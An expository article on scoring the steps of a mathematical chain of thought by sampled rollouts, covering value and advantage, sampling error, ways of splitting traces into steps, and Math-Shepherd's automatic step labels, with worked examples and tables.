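# Scoring the steps of a mathematical chain of thought by sampled outcomes

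## Steps, rollouts and the score of a step

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. A model can therefore write two solutions to the same mathematics problem and reach different answers. A chain of thought, or trace, is the text the model writes between reading a problem and giving its final answer. Some passages in a trace restate the question, others carry out arithmetic, and others correct an earlier mistake.

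Since about 2023, researchers have used repeated sampling to measure what a single passage contributes to a chain of thought. They cut the chain of thought off at some point, have a model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. They compare the counts from just before and just after a passage to see whether the passage changed the odds of a right answer. Researchers have used these counts to label errors in solutions, train models, and explain how a model reached its answer.

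A step is one contiguous piece of the trace, such as a sentence, a line or a paragraph, and the choice of where to divide the trace matters. A prefix is the problem plus all steps up to a given point. A rollout is one sampled continuation from a prefix to a final answer. The completer is the model that writes the rollouts, and it is often the model that wrote the trace.

### Value and advantage

The value of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it ends in the right answer. If $s_t$ stands for the problem and all the steps before step $t$, then

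$$V(s_t) = P(\text{right answer} \mid s_t).$$

The advantage of step $t$ is the value just after the step minus the value just before it:

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose we ask a small model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but the 6 multiples of 15 are counted twice, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Suppose also that the model gets this right on 40% of its attempts, and that one attempt runs as follows.

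| Step | What the model writes | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need the numbers up to 100 that are multiples of 3, of 5, or of both. | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Add the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5, then subtract the multiples of 15. | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| 3 | There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5 and 5 of 15. | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| 4 | Wait, 15 × 6 = 90, so there are 6 multiples of 15, not 5. | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
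| 5 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, so the answer is 47. | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The restatement doesn't change the odds of a correct answer. The plan raises them, since the usual mistake on this problem is to forget the overlap. The slip in step 3 lowers the odds by more than the plan raised them, although 30% of rollouts from that point still reach the correct answer. The correction has the highest score in the trace, which would not have been possible without the slip before it. The five advantages add up to 0.60, which is the final value of 1.00 minus the starting value of 0.40. The same relation holds for any trace, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once.

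Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the prefix is a state and the next step is an action. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) formally define this correspondence in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, with a reward of 1 for a rollout that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the value of a prefix its potential in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, and Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call the advantage of a step its progress in *Rewarding Progress*.

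A variant of the score, the self-advantage of a step, is the same difference but counts the rollouts that match the trace's own final answer, right or wrong. In the example the trace ends in 47, which is right, so the two scores are equal. They differ when a trace ends in a wrong answer. Suppose the model had never noticed its slip and had finished with 48. If 15% of rollouts ended in 48 before the slip and 65% after it, the slip has a self-advantage of +0.50 and an ordinary advantage of −0.45. The slip lowered the model's chance of being right, but it also did much to produce the answer the model gave. Du and colleagues use self-advantage for most of their analyses because they want to explain the model's behaviour, including its failures.

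### A comparison with the model's own alternatives

At any prefix the model could write many different next steps. The value of the prefix is the average of the values that those steps lead to, each weighted by the probability that the model writes it. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of step $a$ after prefix $s$, and $V(s,a)$ is the value once the model has written it, then

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V(s,a), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) = 0.$$

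Advantage therefore averages to zero over the steps the model might have written at that point. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) derives this identity for programs that play Atari games and describes advantage as a relative measure of an action's importance.

Just after the plan, the value is 0.75. Suppose the model then writes the correct counts 60% of the time, which leads to a value of 0.95. It makes the slip 20% of the time, which leads to 0.30, and writes something vaguer 20% of the time, which leads to 0.60. The weighted average of these values is 0.57 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.75, as it must be. The three advantages are +0.20, −0.45 and −0.15, and their weighted average is zero.

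A score of zero means that a step was about as good as what this model usually writes in that place, so a step with real content can still score zero. The same sentence can score high in one model's trace and zero in another's. The correct counts score only +0.20 here because this model was likely to write them anyway, and they would score zero for a model that never miscounts.

One might prefer to compare a step only with the alternatives to it, leaving the step itself out of the average. Du and colleagues prove that this changes the score by a simple factor:

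$$A_{\text{without } a} = \frac{A(s,a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The slip has a probability of 0.20, so the result is −0.45 / 0.80, or about −0.56. The correction is small here, but it grows without limit as a step's probability approaches 1. The formula is hard to apply in practice because somebody must decide when two differently worded sentences count as the same step, so Du and colleagues did not test it.

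The cancellation has two conditions. First, it applies to the steps the model might have written at one point, not to the successive steps of one trace, whose advantages added up to 0.60 above. Traces selected because they ended correctly will contain more gains than losses, and Bachmann and colleagues prove that the value never falls, on average, along correct traces. Second, the completer must be the model that wrote the trace. If a stronger or weaker model writes the rollouts, the scores measure how useful the step is to that model, and they need not average to zero.

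### Sampling error

Researchers estimate a value by sampling $N$ rollouts and taking the fraction that succeed, because they can't read it directly off the model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) points out that language makes this unusually easy. A prefix is only text, so feeding it back to the model restores the exact situation, whereas most reinforcement learning environments can restart only from the beginning.

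The fraction varies from one batch of rollouts to the next. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ for a true value $p$. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, and both contribute error. When the two values are close together, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The number of rollouts per step varies widely between studies. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 8 to label training data. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used 100 to find influential sentences. The table gives the error at a value of 0.5, where it is largest.

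| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of a value | Standard error of a difference | Study with this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | Du and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Bogdan and colleagues |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Bachmann and colleagues |

With 8 rollouts per prefix, most of the step scores in the worked example would be hard to distinguish from noise. The restatement's true advantage is zero, but its measured advantage would be at least 0.25 above or below zero in about 44% of repetitions. The plan's +0.35 would be about one and a half standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence. Sampling error also affects neighbouring steps together when the same batch of rollouts is used to measure the success rate after one step and before the next. If the batch after the plan succeeds more often than expected by chance, the plan's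 score will be too high and the slip's too low.

Small samples can still be useful in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased with any number of rollouts, so errors can average out over the many steps in a training run. This averaging doesn't help a reader who wants to know about one particular sentence. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the value by more than 0.1. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size between two neighbouring prefixes, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 392 rollouts per prefix. With 50 rollouts per prefix, the smallest change detectable with the same reliability is about 0.28.

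A count of zero should be read with similar care, since it doesn't show that a prefix's value is zero. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 76 prefixes from which none of 8 rollouts had succeeded. After 64 rollouts, 28 of the prefixes had produced at least one success. This is to be expected, because a prefix with a value of 0.05 fails all 8 rollouts about two times in three.

The problem is worse for models that write extended reasoning before answering, because they produce hundreds of steps per problem, sometimes more than a thousand, and most steps barely change the value. Suppose that a trace has 300 steps, that 6 of them matter, and that a researcher tests each step separately at the 5% level. About 15 of the other 294 will pass the test by chance, so false alarms will outnumber real findings even if the test detects all 6. Du and colleagues checked this on real traces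 by splitting each set of 50 rollouts into two halves. Of the steps that a step-by-step test flagged in one half, only 10% to 36% replicated in the other, depending on the model and the score used. In their simulations, a standard correction for repeated testing removed nearly all the false alarms, but the corrected test detected at most one in twenty jumps of 0.2. They instead use changepoint detection, which pools many neighbouring prefixes to find where the value settles at a new level.

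Ranking the steps and reporting the top few has the same problem. If all 100 steps in a trace had a true advantage of zero, the highest measured advantage would still typically be around 0.6, given 8 rollouts per prefix and values near 0.5. *Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) restarts traces at each step, mostly with four continuations, and acknowledges that it uses the same continuations to select its top steps and to score them. Choosing the steps with one set of rollouts and scoring them with a fresh set avoids the problem. When Du and colleagues did this with the steps that the separate tests had flagged, the measured effects shrank to between 15% and 59% of their original size.

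More rollouts don't help with a problem that the model always solves. If the value at the start is 1, every next step that the model might write must also lead to a value of 1, because an average of numbers no greater than 1 can equal 1 only if all of them do, so every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero for a problem that the model never solves, where the starting value is 0. Between these extremes, the advantages available at a prefix of value $p$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at a value of 0.5 but only 0.14 at 0.98. Bogdan and colleagues therefore tried 1,000 problems ten times each and kept ten challenging ones that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This choice is sensible, but it means that findings about important steps mostly describe problems that a model solves only some of the time.

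### Five questions about a step

Even with unlimited rollouts and exact values, we would still need to establish what a reader can conclude from a high score. There are at least five separate questions: whether the step is correct, whether it helps, whether it is necessary, whether it influences the answer, and whether a reader can see that influence.

Correctness is a property of the step itself, which a mathematician can judge without any sampling. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with value, which is a forecast of what the completer will do next. A completer can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. The slip in the example is false, yet 30% of rollouts recover from it. Under one labelling rule that Zhang and colleagues tried, a step counts as correct if any of 8 rollouts succeeds, and the slip would pass that test 94% of the time. If the model had instead decided in step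 2 to go through all 100 numbers, the method would have been sound, but the step's value might have fallen with a small completer that often loses count.

Advantage measures how much a step helps a particular completer. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a step that merely restates the question. A very capable completer succeeds equally often with or without it, so the step scores about zero. But with that completer, a step that would have rescued a weaker model may also score zero. The score also depends on the measure used. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) scores a step without rollouts, by the change in the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the right answer. This is closer to measuring how ready the model is to answer immediately, so a plan that helps only after several more lines of work could score poorly even if it raises the value considerably.

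A step that a solution cannot do without may still score poorly, because rollouts that start before the step are free to include it. Bachmann and colleagues mention a long multiplication that the model performs reliably but still has to perform. The value is as high before the multiplication as after it, since nearly every rollout from the earlier prefix will carry it out. Du and colleagues make the same point with the parts of a logical expression. Suppose a model writes a certain step 98% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time, and that it always fails otherwise. The value before the step is 0.882, so the step's advantage is only 0.018. Measured against the alternatives alone, its advantage would be 0.90. An advantage near zero is therefore weak evidence that a step is dispensable.

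A step's influence is its effect on which answer comes out, right or wrong. A step that moves most rollouts from 48 to 46 changes the outcome a great deal but has zero advantage, because both answers are wrong. Bogdan and colleagues capture such changes by comparing the distributions of final answers using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Du and colleagues object that this measure doesn't show the direction of a change and can rise because of shifts among answers of no interest. Self-advantage shows the direction, but only for the answer the trace reached. Steps can also depend on one another. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* separately scores how strongly later reasoning relies on a step, on the grounds that two steps can matter equally to what follows but push the answer in opposite directions.

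A step may have a large effect without looking important to a reader. Du and colleagues describe two steps with nearly the same wording in one trace for a geometry problem. In the first, the model writes that it may have misread the set-up, and in the second, that it may have misplaced a point. The first step did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual, correct answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

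## Deciding where one step ends and the next begins

The worked example put each step on its own line, but real traces mix prose, equations and backtracking, so researchers have to choose where to split them. *TRACES* (2026), a study of when a model can stop reasoning early, lists the conventions in use and finds no consensus on what counts as one step, although splitting at paragraph breaks is the most common. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also splits there and notes that few studies have tested whether any rule is a good one.

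### Six ways to cut a trace

The simplest cuts are at line breaks, blank lines between paragraphs, or the ends of sentences. Other cuts need a calculation or a second pass. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, a reinforcement learning method, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut long traces into blocks of equal length and short traces at tokens to which the model had given a low probability. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) taught models to mark the boundaries in their own solutions.

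| Cut | Used by | What it tends to join | What it tends to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | Kazemnejad and colleagues | Several sentences on one line | A derivation set out over several lines |
| Blank line | Du and colleagues | Sentences with different functions in one paragraph | An equation from the sentence that introduces it |
| End of sentence | Bogdan and colleagues | Several calculations in one long sentence | An argument that runs over several sentences |
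| Fixed number of tokens | Guo and colleagues, for long traces | Whatever falls inside the block | Sentences and equations, at arbitrary points |
| Low-probability tokens | Guo and colleagues, for short traces | Stretches that the model writes with little doubt | Sentences and equations, at an uncertain word or digit |
| Marks made by a model | Xiong and colleagues | An explanation and its equations | Stretches with different purposes |

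*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) measured how often a paragraph, meaning the text between blank lines, mixes functions such as derivation and checking. It found that 82.2% of paragraphs had a single function, about 16% had two, and 2% had more. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence raised the share of single-function pieces from 73.2% to 89.0% and the average number of pieces per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences for a similar reason: they consider them more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps.

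The same delimiter, such as a blank line, can produce steps of very different sizes in different models. Xiong and colleagues report that most open models that reason at length before answering produce more than 150 blank-line steps per trace, each about 30 tokens long. That is about the length of a sentence in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, which averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied one blank-line rule to four models, and the resulting exclusions ranged from 0.0% to 14.0%. The rule allowed at most eight steps, so the last step in longer traces contained all the remaining reasoning.

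Some researchers look for particular words instead. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts a new step at phrases such as "Wait", because the passages that follow often contain redundant checks. In the worked example, this rule would separate the slip in step 3 from the correction in step 4, which begins with "Wait". *RREDCoT* (2026), which divides reward among the segments of a trace, argues that keyword cuts are anthropomorphic and may suit the training algorithm poorly.

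### The telescoping sum

The choice of cut changes the score of each step but not their total. For a trace with $T$ steps, write out the advantages one after another:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = \big[V(s_2) - V(s_1)\big] + \big[V(s_3) - V(s_2)\big] + \dots + \big[V(s_{T+1}) - V(s_T)\big].$$

The values in between cancel, as they did in the worked example. Once the trace has given its final answer nothing is left to sample, and the last value equals the outcome $R$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum therefore reduces to

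$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = R - V(s_1).$$

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The same cancellation works for any run of neighbouring steps. If we merge steps $i$ to $j$ into one, the advantage of the merged step is

$$V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_i) = \sum_{t=i}^{j} A_t.$$

In the worked example, the slip has an advantage of −0.45 and the correction after it has an advantage of +0.60. A model could easily have written both in one paragraph, and splitting at blank lines would then treat them as a single step with an advantage of 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15. A reader of the scores would see a mildly helpful passage about counting multiples and miss the most harmful and most helpful steps in the trace.

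The advantages still sum to 0.60 after the merger, but the sum of their absolute values falls from 1.50 for the original five steps to 0.60 for the remaining four. Merging steps can never increase the sum of absolute values, because a gain and a loss within the same step cancel. Coarse steps can therefore make a trace look like steady progress when the model nearly failed on the way.

The identity holds for every cut, including one through the middle of a number, so it gives no reason to prefer one cut over another. Guo and colleagues use this freedom to let a segment start and end at any token, even if the segment doesn't make sense on its own.

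### What finer steps cost

Each additional boundary needs its own batch of rollouts. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400. If the trace is 4,208 tokens long and the average rollout is half that length, the completer must generate about 30 million tokens to score it, some 7,200 times the length of the trace. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces, which implies about 288,000 rollouts and 600 million tokens. Scoring every token of one trace in the same way would take about 420,000 rollouts.

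Even this budget is small for the effects in question. For values near 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 at the 5% significance level requires about 392 rollouts per prefix, by the standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions. That is some 56,000 rollouts for a trace of 144 sentences. Because the sum of the advantages telescopes, if such a trace starts at a value of 0.5 and ends in the right answer, its advantages must add up to 0.5 and average about 0.0035. Single steps can have much larger advantages, but only if other steps offset them or contribute almost nothing.

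Shorter steps require more rollouts, and how many more depends on how the value changes within a step. Suppose we cut every step in half and each half accounts for half of the change. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so measuring the halved effects with the same relative precision would take four times as many rollouts per prefix. With twice as many prefixes, the total number of rollouts would rise eightfold. If the whole change happens at one phrase instead, one of the halves keeps the full effect. The total then only doubles, and we learn more precisely where the change took place.

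Du and colleagues model the value as a series of flat stretches separated by jumps, and their tests for trends within the stretches support this model. But gradual change can also go undetected when the steps are small. If the value climbs by 0.30 over five sentences, at 0.06 each, no sentence passes their threshold of 0.1, although the paragraph containing all five would. Their finding that only 1.8% of steps in a small model's solutions were consequential therefore applies to steps separated by blank lines, and dividing the solutions differently could give a different share.

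How a trace is divided into steps could also affect Du and colleagues' comparison of how models arrive at wrong answers. They call a climb sudden if a single step covers at least half of it. By this definition, a model with its thinking mode on reached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%, while models with the mode off reached theirs suddenly in about half. The thinking traces had hundreds of steps and the others mostly dozens, so part of the difference may come from dividing the thinking traces more finely.

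### Teaching a model to mark its own steps

Xiong and colleagues wanted steps that a judge model could assess one at a time. They found splitting at blank lines unsuitable because models tend to put a blank line before and after every equation. In one solution, this method put the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" in one step and the equation they introduce in the next.

They wrote three rules for a better unit, which they call a chunk. A chunk should serve one clear purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out a self-contained calculation. Its lines should form a continuous chain of reasoning. A new chunk should begin when the solution enters a new phase, such as moving from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

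The researchers then trained two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, to follow these rules while writing:

1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept up to four correct ones per problem.
2. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, received the rules and inserted markers around the chunks in each solution. It made eight attempts per solution.
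3. The researchers kept only attempts that reproduced the original text exactly and used the markers properly.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on the marked solutions, so that it learned to write the markers as it went along.

The trained models produced about a third fewer steps, with slightly longer solutions and no loss of accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Cut | Steps per solution | Tokens per solution | Accuracy on MATH500 |
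|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Blank lines | 9.6 | 686.7 | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Model's own chunks | 6.0 | 714.1 | 44.7% |
| 7 billion | Blank lines | 9.9 | 733.0 | 73.3% |
| 7 billion | Model's own chunks | 6.8 | 768.1 | 73.3% |

Xiong and colleagues found that dividing solutions into self-marked chunks instead of at blank lines cut the number of steps to label from 5.46 million to 3.46 million, or 37%, which meant fewer rollouts. They sampled 16 completions after each chunk to label it as good or bad. Even with fewer steps, this took about 14 days on eight A100 processors with the 7-billion-parameter model.

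They also used the smaller model to test whether the chunks produced better judges. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, a benchmark where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution, as marked by human annotators. Under one labelling rule, a chunk was good if any of the 16 completions succeeded. Under the other, it was good if the success rate after the chunk, divided by the rate before it, was above a threshold. They trained judges on each kind of label, either by supervised learning, in which the judge learns from labelled examples, or by reinforcement learning.

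| Training of the judge | Labelling rule | Score with blank lines | Score with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Any success | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised | Ratio | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Any success | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ratio | 31.0 | 36.2 |

The chunks made almost no difference under supervised learning but added about four to five points under reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues suggest that chunking removes noisy and uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise. The result supports using chunks to train this kind of judge, but it is weaker evidence on whether they are the right unit for explaining a trace. The comparison covers one small model, and the researchers lacked the resources to try the method on models that reason at length, where they expect it to help most.

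A coherent chunk can also hide a mistake. In the solution quoted above, the chunk that reunites the sentence with its equation begins with a correct substitution and ends with a wrong formula for the magnitude of a fraction, and one label has to cover both. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of the approach without fine-tuning. It instructs the model to put tags around each step, which lets the model decide what counts as a step.

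### Cutting where the model hesitates

Much of the training work from 2025 and 2026 ignores the layout of the text and looks for places where the solution could have gone another way. Guo and colleagues call a token a cutpoint if the model gave it a probability below a threshold they set at 0.9. Between cutpoints the model is nearly certain of each next token, so the value can change little and rollouts there would mostly be wasted. If segment $k$ contains $n_k$ cutpoints, they choose boundaries that minimise $\sum_k n_k^2$, which spreads the cutpoints as evenly as possible across segments.

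Their example is a word problem about selling trees. The model should have multiplied 24 maple trees by $300 but wrote 600 × 300, and the 6 in 600 was a low-probability token. Splitting at line breaks would put this error in the same step as the words around it, while splitting at the digit can isolate the point where the model went wrong.

Guo and colleagues compared three ways of dividing solutions into steps by training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Cutpoints gave higher test accuracy than line breaks or fixed-length blocks, with the smallest sampling budget of the three. When the researchers varied segment size, segments with two cutpoints did only slightly better than segments with five, while segments with 100 did much worse. With a larger model and harder problems, cutpoints only matched line breaks but needed far fewer segments.

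For long traces, the same researchers went back to fixed blocks, using 600 tokens in their main experiment. A block of that length will almost always contain some uncertain tokens, and equal lengths allow a fair comparison between alternative continuations. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) gives another reason for equal lengths. It scores text by the average probability that a larger model assigns to its tokens, and finds that longer steps score higher whether or not they are better. Rollout scores don't have this bias, but the value still has more opportunity to change over a longer step.

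To prepare data for a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, divided solutions where the model generating them was uncertain, at the 2% of tokens with the lowest probability. In one model's solutions, only 2.7% of these tokens were line breaks, while 29% were conjunctions and 21% were in formulas, which made up less than 4% of the text. Preparing the data took less than 70% of the resources used for each of two earlier reward models, but those projects also made different choices about sampling, so the saving can't be attributed entirely to how the steps were divided.

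These figures seem to show that line breaks are poor boundaries, but the figures depend on the model. In solutions by a second model, line breaks made up 6.7% of the uncertain tokens and 2.5% of all tokens, so they were uncertain more often than the average token. A model may also assign high probability to a line break but not to any one token after it. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) uses this uncertainty about how the next line starts and places boundaries where token probability dips, on the grounds that a new segment can usually start in many ways.

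A model's uncertainty about the next word may not affect the answer. For example, it may be uncertain between "so" and "therefore" but continue identically after either, a problem that *RREDCoT* calls the trap of synonyms. To address this, *RREDCoT* first splits the text at line breaks, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the least uncertainty. *Believe Your Model* (2026) found that cutting only at uncertain tokens made steps too short, so it imposed a minimum length. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) keeps only uncertain tokens that signal a transition, such as "thus" or "however", and moves each cut to the end of a sentence.

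Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text as it produces each new token. In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split traces at blank lines and used attention only to choose which of these boundaries to start new rollouts from. They measured how much attention each step received from steps at least four places later, took the top 20% of steps by this measure, and started new rollouts from the two earliest.

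With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using attention to choose where rollouts start gave an average accuracy of 56.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. An earlier method that starts rollouts at the most uncertain tokens gave 55.1%, and starting from the first two steps of every trace gave 55.4%. Attention therefore seems to help beyond its preference for early steps, but only by about one point.

### A choice of scale

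The value of a prefix doesn't depend on how researchers divide it into steps. In principle, a trace has a value after every token, and step boundaries only determine where researchers measure it. Widely spaced boundaries can miss a brief drop in value, while closely spaced ones require more computation and mostly record changes too small to distinguish from estimation error.

Some cuts still suit a given purpose better than others. A researcher looking for a mistake needs steps short enough to separate it from its correction, while one testing whether a plan helped needs the whole plan in one step. *Know When to Stop* (2026), which aims to shorten traces, places its boundaries where the model's intermediate answer changes. This suits a study of how that answer shifts back and forth, but it would leave a long stretch of useful preparation as a single step.

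The exact position of step boundaries may hardly matter for choosing among finished solutions. *AdaptiveStep* reports a test in which four reward models each picked the best of 64 solutions, first using scores at their usual boundaries and then using scores at five random positions. Accuracy changed by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and one model did better with the random positions. A claim about a particular step depends more on the boundaries, because moving one by a single sentence can combine values of −0.45 and +0.60 into +0.15.

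## Math-Shepherd and automatic labels for steps

Researchers first scored steps by sampled outcomes to avoid paying people to label them. A process reward model learns from solutions with a label on every step, and early projects hired people to write those labels.

### Labelling steps by hand

In the DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues gave annotators a GSM8K problem, a reference solution and a model's solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

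Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a test that required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later dropped four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with their colleagues, which removed about a fifth of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, but they agreed much less on whether a solution that reached the right answer was sound throughout. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, was only 0.34 for that judgment.

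OpenAI repeated the exercise at about 80 times the scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 1,085,590 labels on solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Quality control left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, which became known as the PRM800K dataset. The human labels distinguished correctness from progress. A neutral label meant that a step was correct and reasonable, a positive label meant that it also made progress towards the solution, and a negative label covered everything else.

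Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and they stopped reading each solution at its first negative step. To make the most of the labellers' time, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had wrong answers. The finished reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions for each. On newer exam questions, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether final answers are right, and 61.3% for majority voting. Human labels were too expensive for the controlled comparisons the researchers wanted, so they used their large reward model instead of people to label data for smaller ones.

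### Labels from completions

Learning the value of a prefix from final answers alone takes less computation. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) labelled every prefix of a solution with that solution's outcome, 1 or 0, and trained a model to predict the label. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average outcome of the training solutions that share the prefix, which estimates the prefix's value. In practice, few solutions share a long prefix, so the model has to generalise from similar prefixes.

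A month later, in December 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, measured the value of each prefix directly. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution after the step, had a completer finish it $N$ times, and compared each final answer with the known one. If $c_t$ of the completions after step $t$ are right, the step can receive either of two labels:

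$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c_t}{N}, \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c_t = 0. \end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share of completions that succeed, while the hard label marks a step as good if any completion succeeds. If two of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

Two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions per training problem. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. A separate model, LLemma-7B, wrote eight completions after each step. If an average solution has six steps, that comes to about 21 million completions.

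Wang, Li and colleagues trained their reward model on the hard labels, because a language model can learn to predict one of two tokens without changes to its design. To rank complete solutions, they gave each one the score of its lowest-scoring step.

### Values, not advantages

Both kinds of label describe the value of the prefix that ends with the step. They are not advantages, because they don't subtract the value before the step. The worked example about multiples of 3 and 5 shows the difference between value and advantage, if we treat its values as those of the completer.

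| Step | Expected soft label | Chance of a good hard label with 8 completions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | 0.40 | 98% | 0.00 |
| 2. Plan | 0.75 | over 99% | +0.35 |
| 3. Slip | 0.30 | 94% | −0.45 |
| 4. Correction | 0.90 | over 99% | +0.60 |
| 5. Final answer | 1.00 | 100% | +0.10 |

The final step has the highest soft label, although most of the reasoning came before it. The restatement and the slip have similar soft labels, although the restatement left the chance of a correct answer unchanged and the slip lowered it the most. All five steps would usually have a hard label of "good".

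Xiong and colleagues make the same criticism by comparing a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% with one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. A label based on value alone rates the harmful step higher. Setlur and colleagues show how this can mislead beam search, which keeps only the best few partial solutions at each stage. In their example, ranking by value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 because it follows a strong prefix, and drops a step that raises the chance by 0.20 because it follows a weak one.

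Later papers describe the labels inconsistently. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) correctly describes them as the probability of eventually reaching the right answer and contrasts them with measures of progress between steps. Du and colleagues say that Math-Shepherd's potential is mathematically equivalent to advantage, which doesn't match the formulas above.

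Subtracting each soft label from the next converts the labels into advantages, although the first step also needs the value of the bare problem. But with eight completions the results would be very noisy, and they would measure what helps LLemma-7B rather than the model that wrote the solution. Hard labels discard too much information for this conversion, since a fall in value from 0.75 to 0.30 usually leaves the label at 1.

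### The check against 160 steps

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the labels by labelling 160 steps from GSM8K manually. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with the manual labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions. The researchers attribute this to false positives, which are wrong steps that receive a good label.

The decline follows from the definition of the hard label. If a completer reaches the right answer from a prefix with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ completions succeeds is

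$$P(\text{good label}) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose a step is wrong but the completer still reaches the correct answer from it 10% of the time. The step receives a good label with probability 0.34 from four completions and 0.57 from eight. As the number of completions grows, the probability approaches 1 for any step from which the completer can reach the correct answer.

More completions also make correct steps less likely to be labeled wrong by chance. Overall accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall. Suppose 80 of 100 steps are correct and have a value of 0.70, while the other 20 are wrong and have a value of 0.10.

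| Completions per step | Correct steps labelled good | Wrong steps labelled good | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 91% | 19% | 89% |
| 4 | 99% | 34% | 92% |
| 8 | over 99% | 57% | 89% |
| 16 | over 99% | 81% | 84% |

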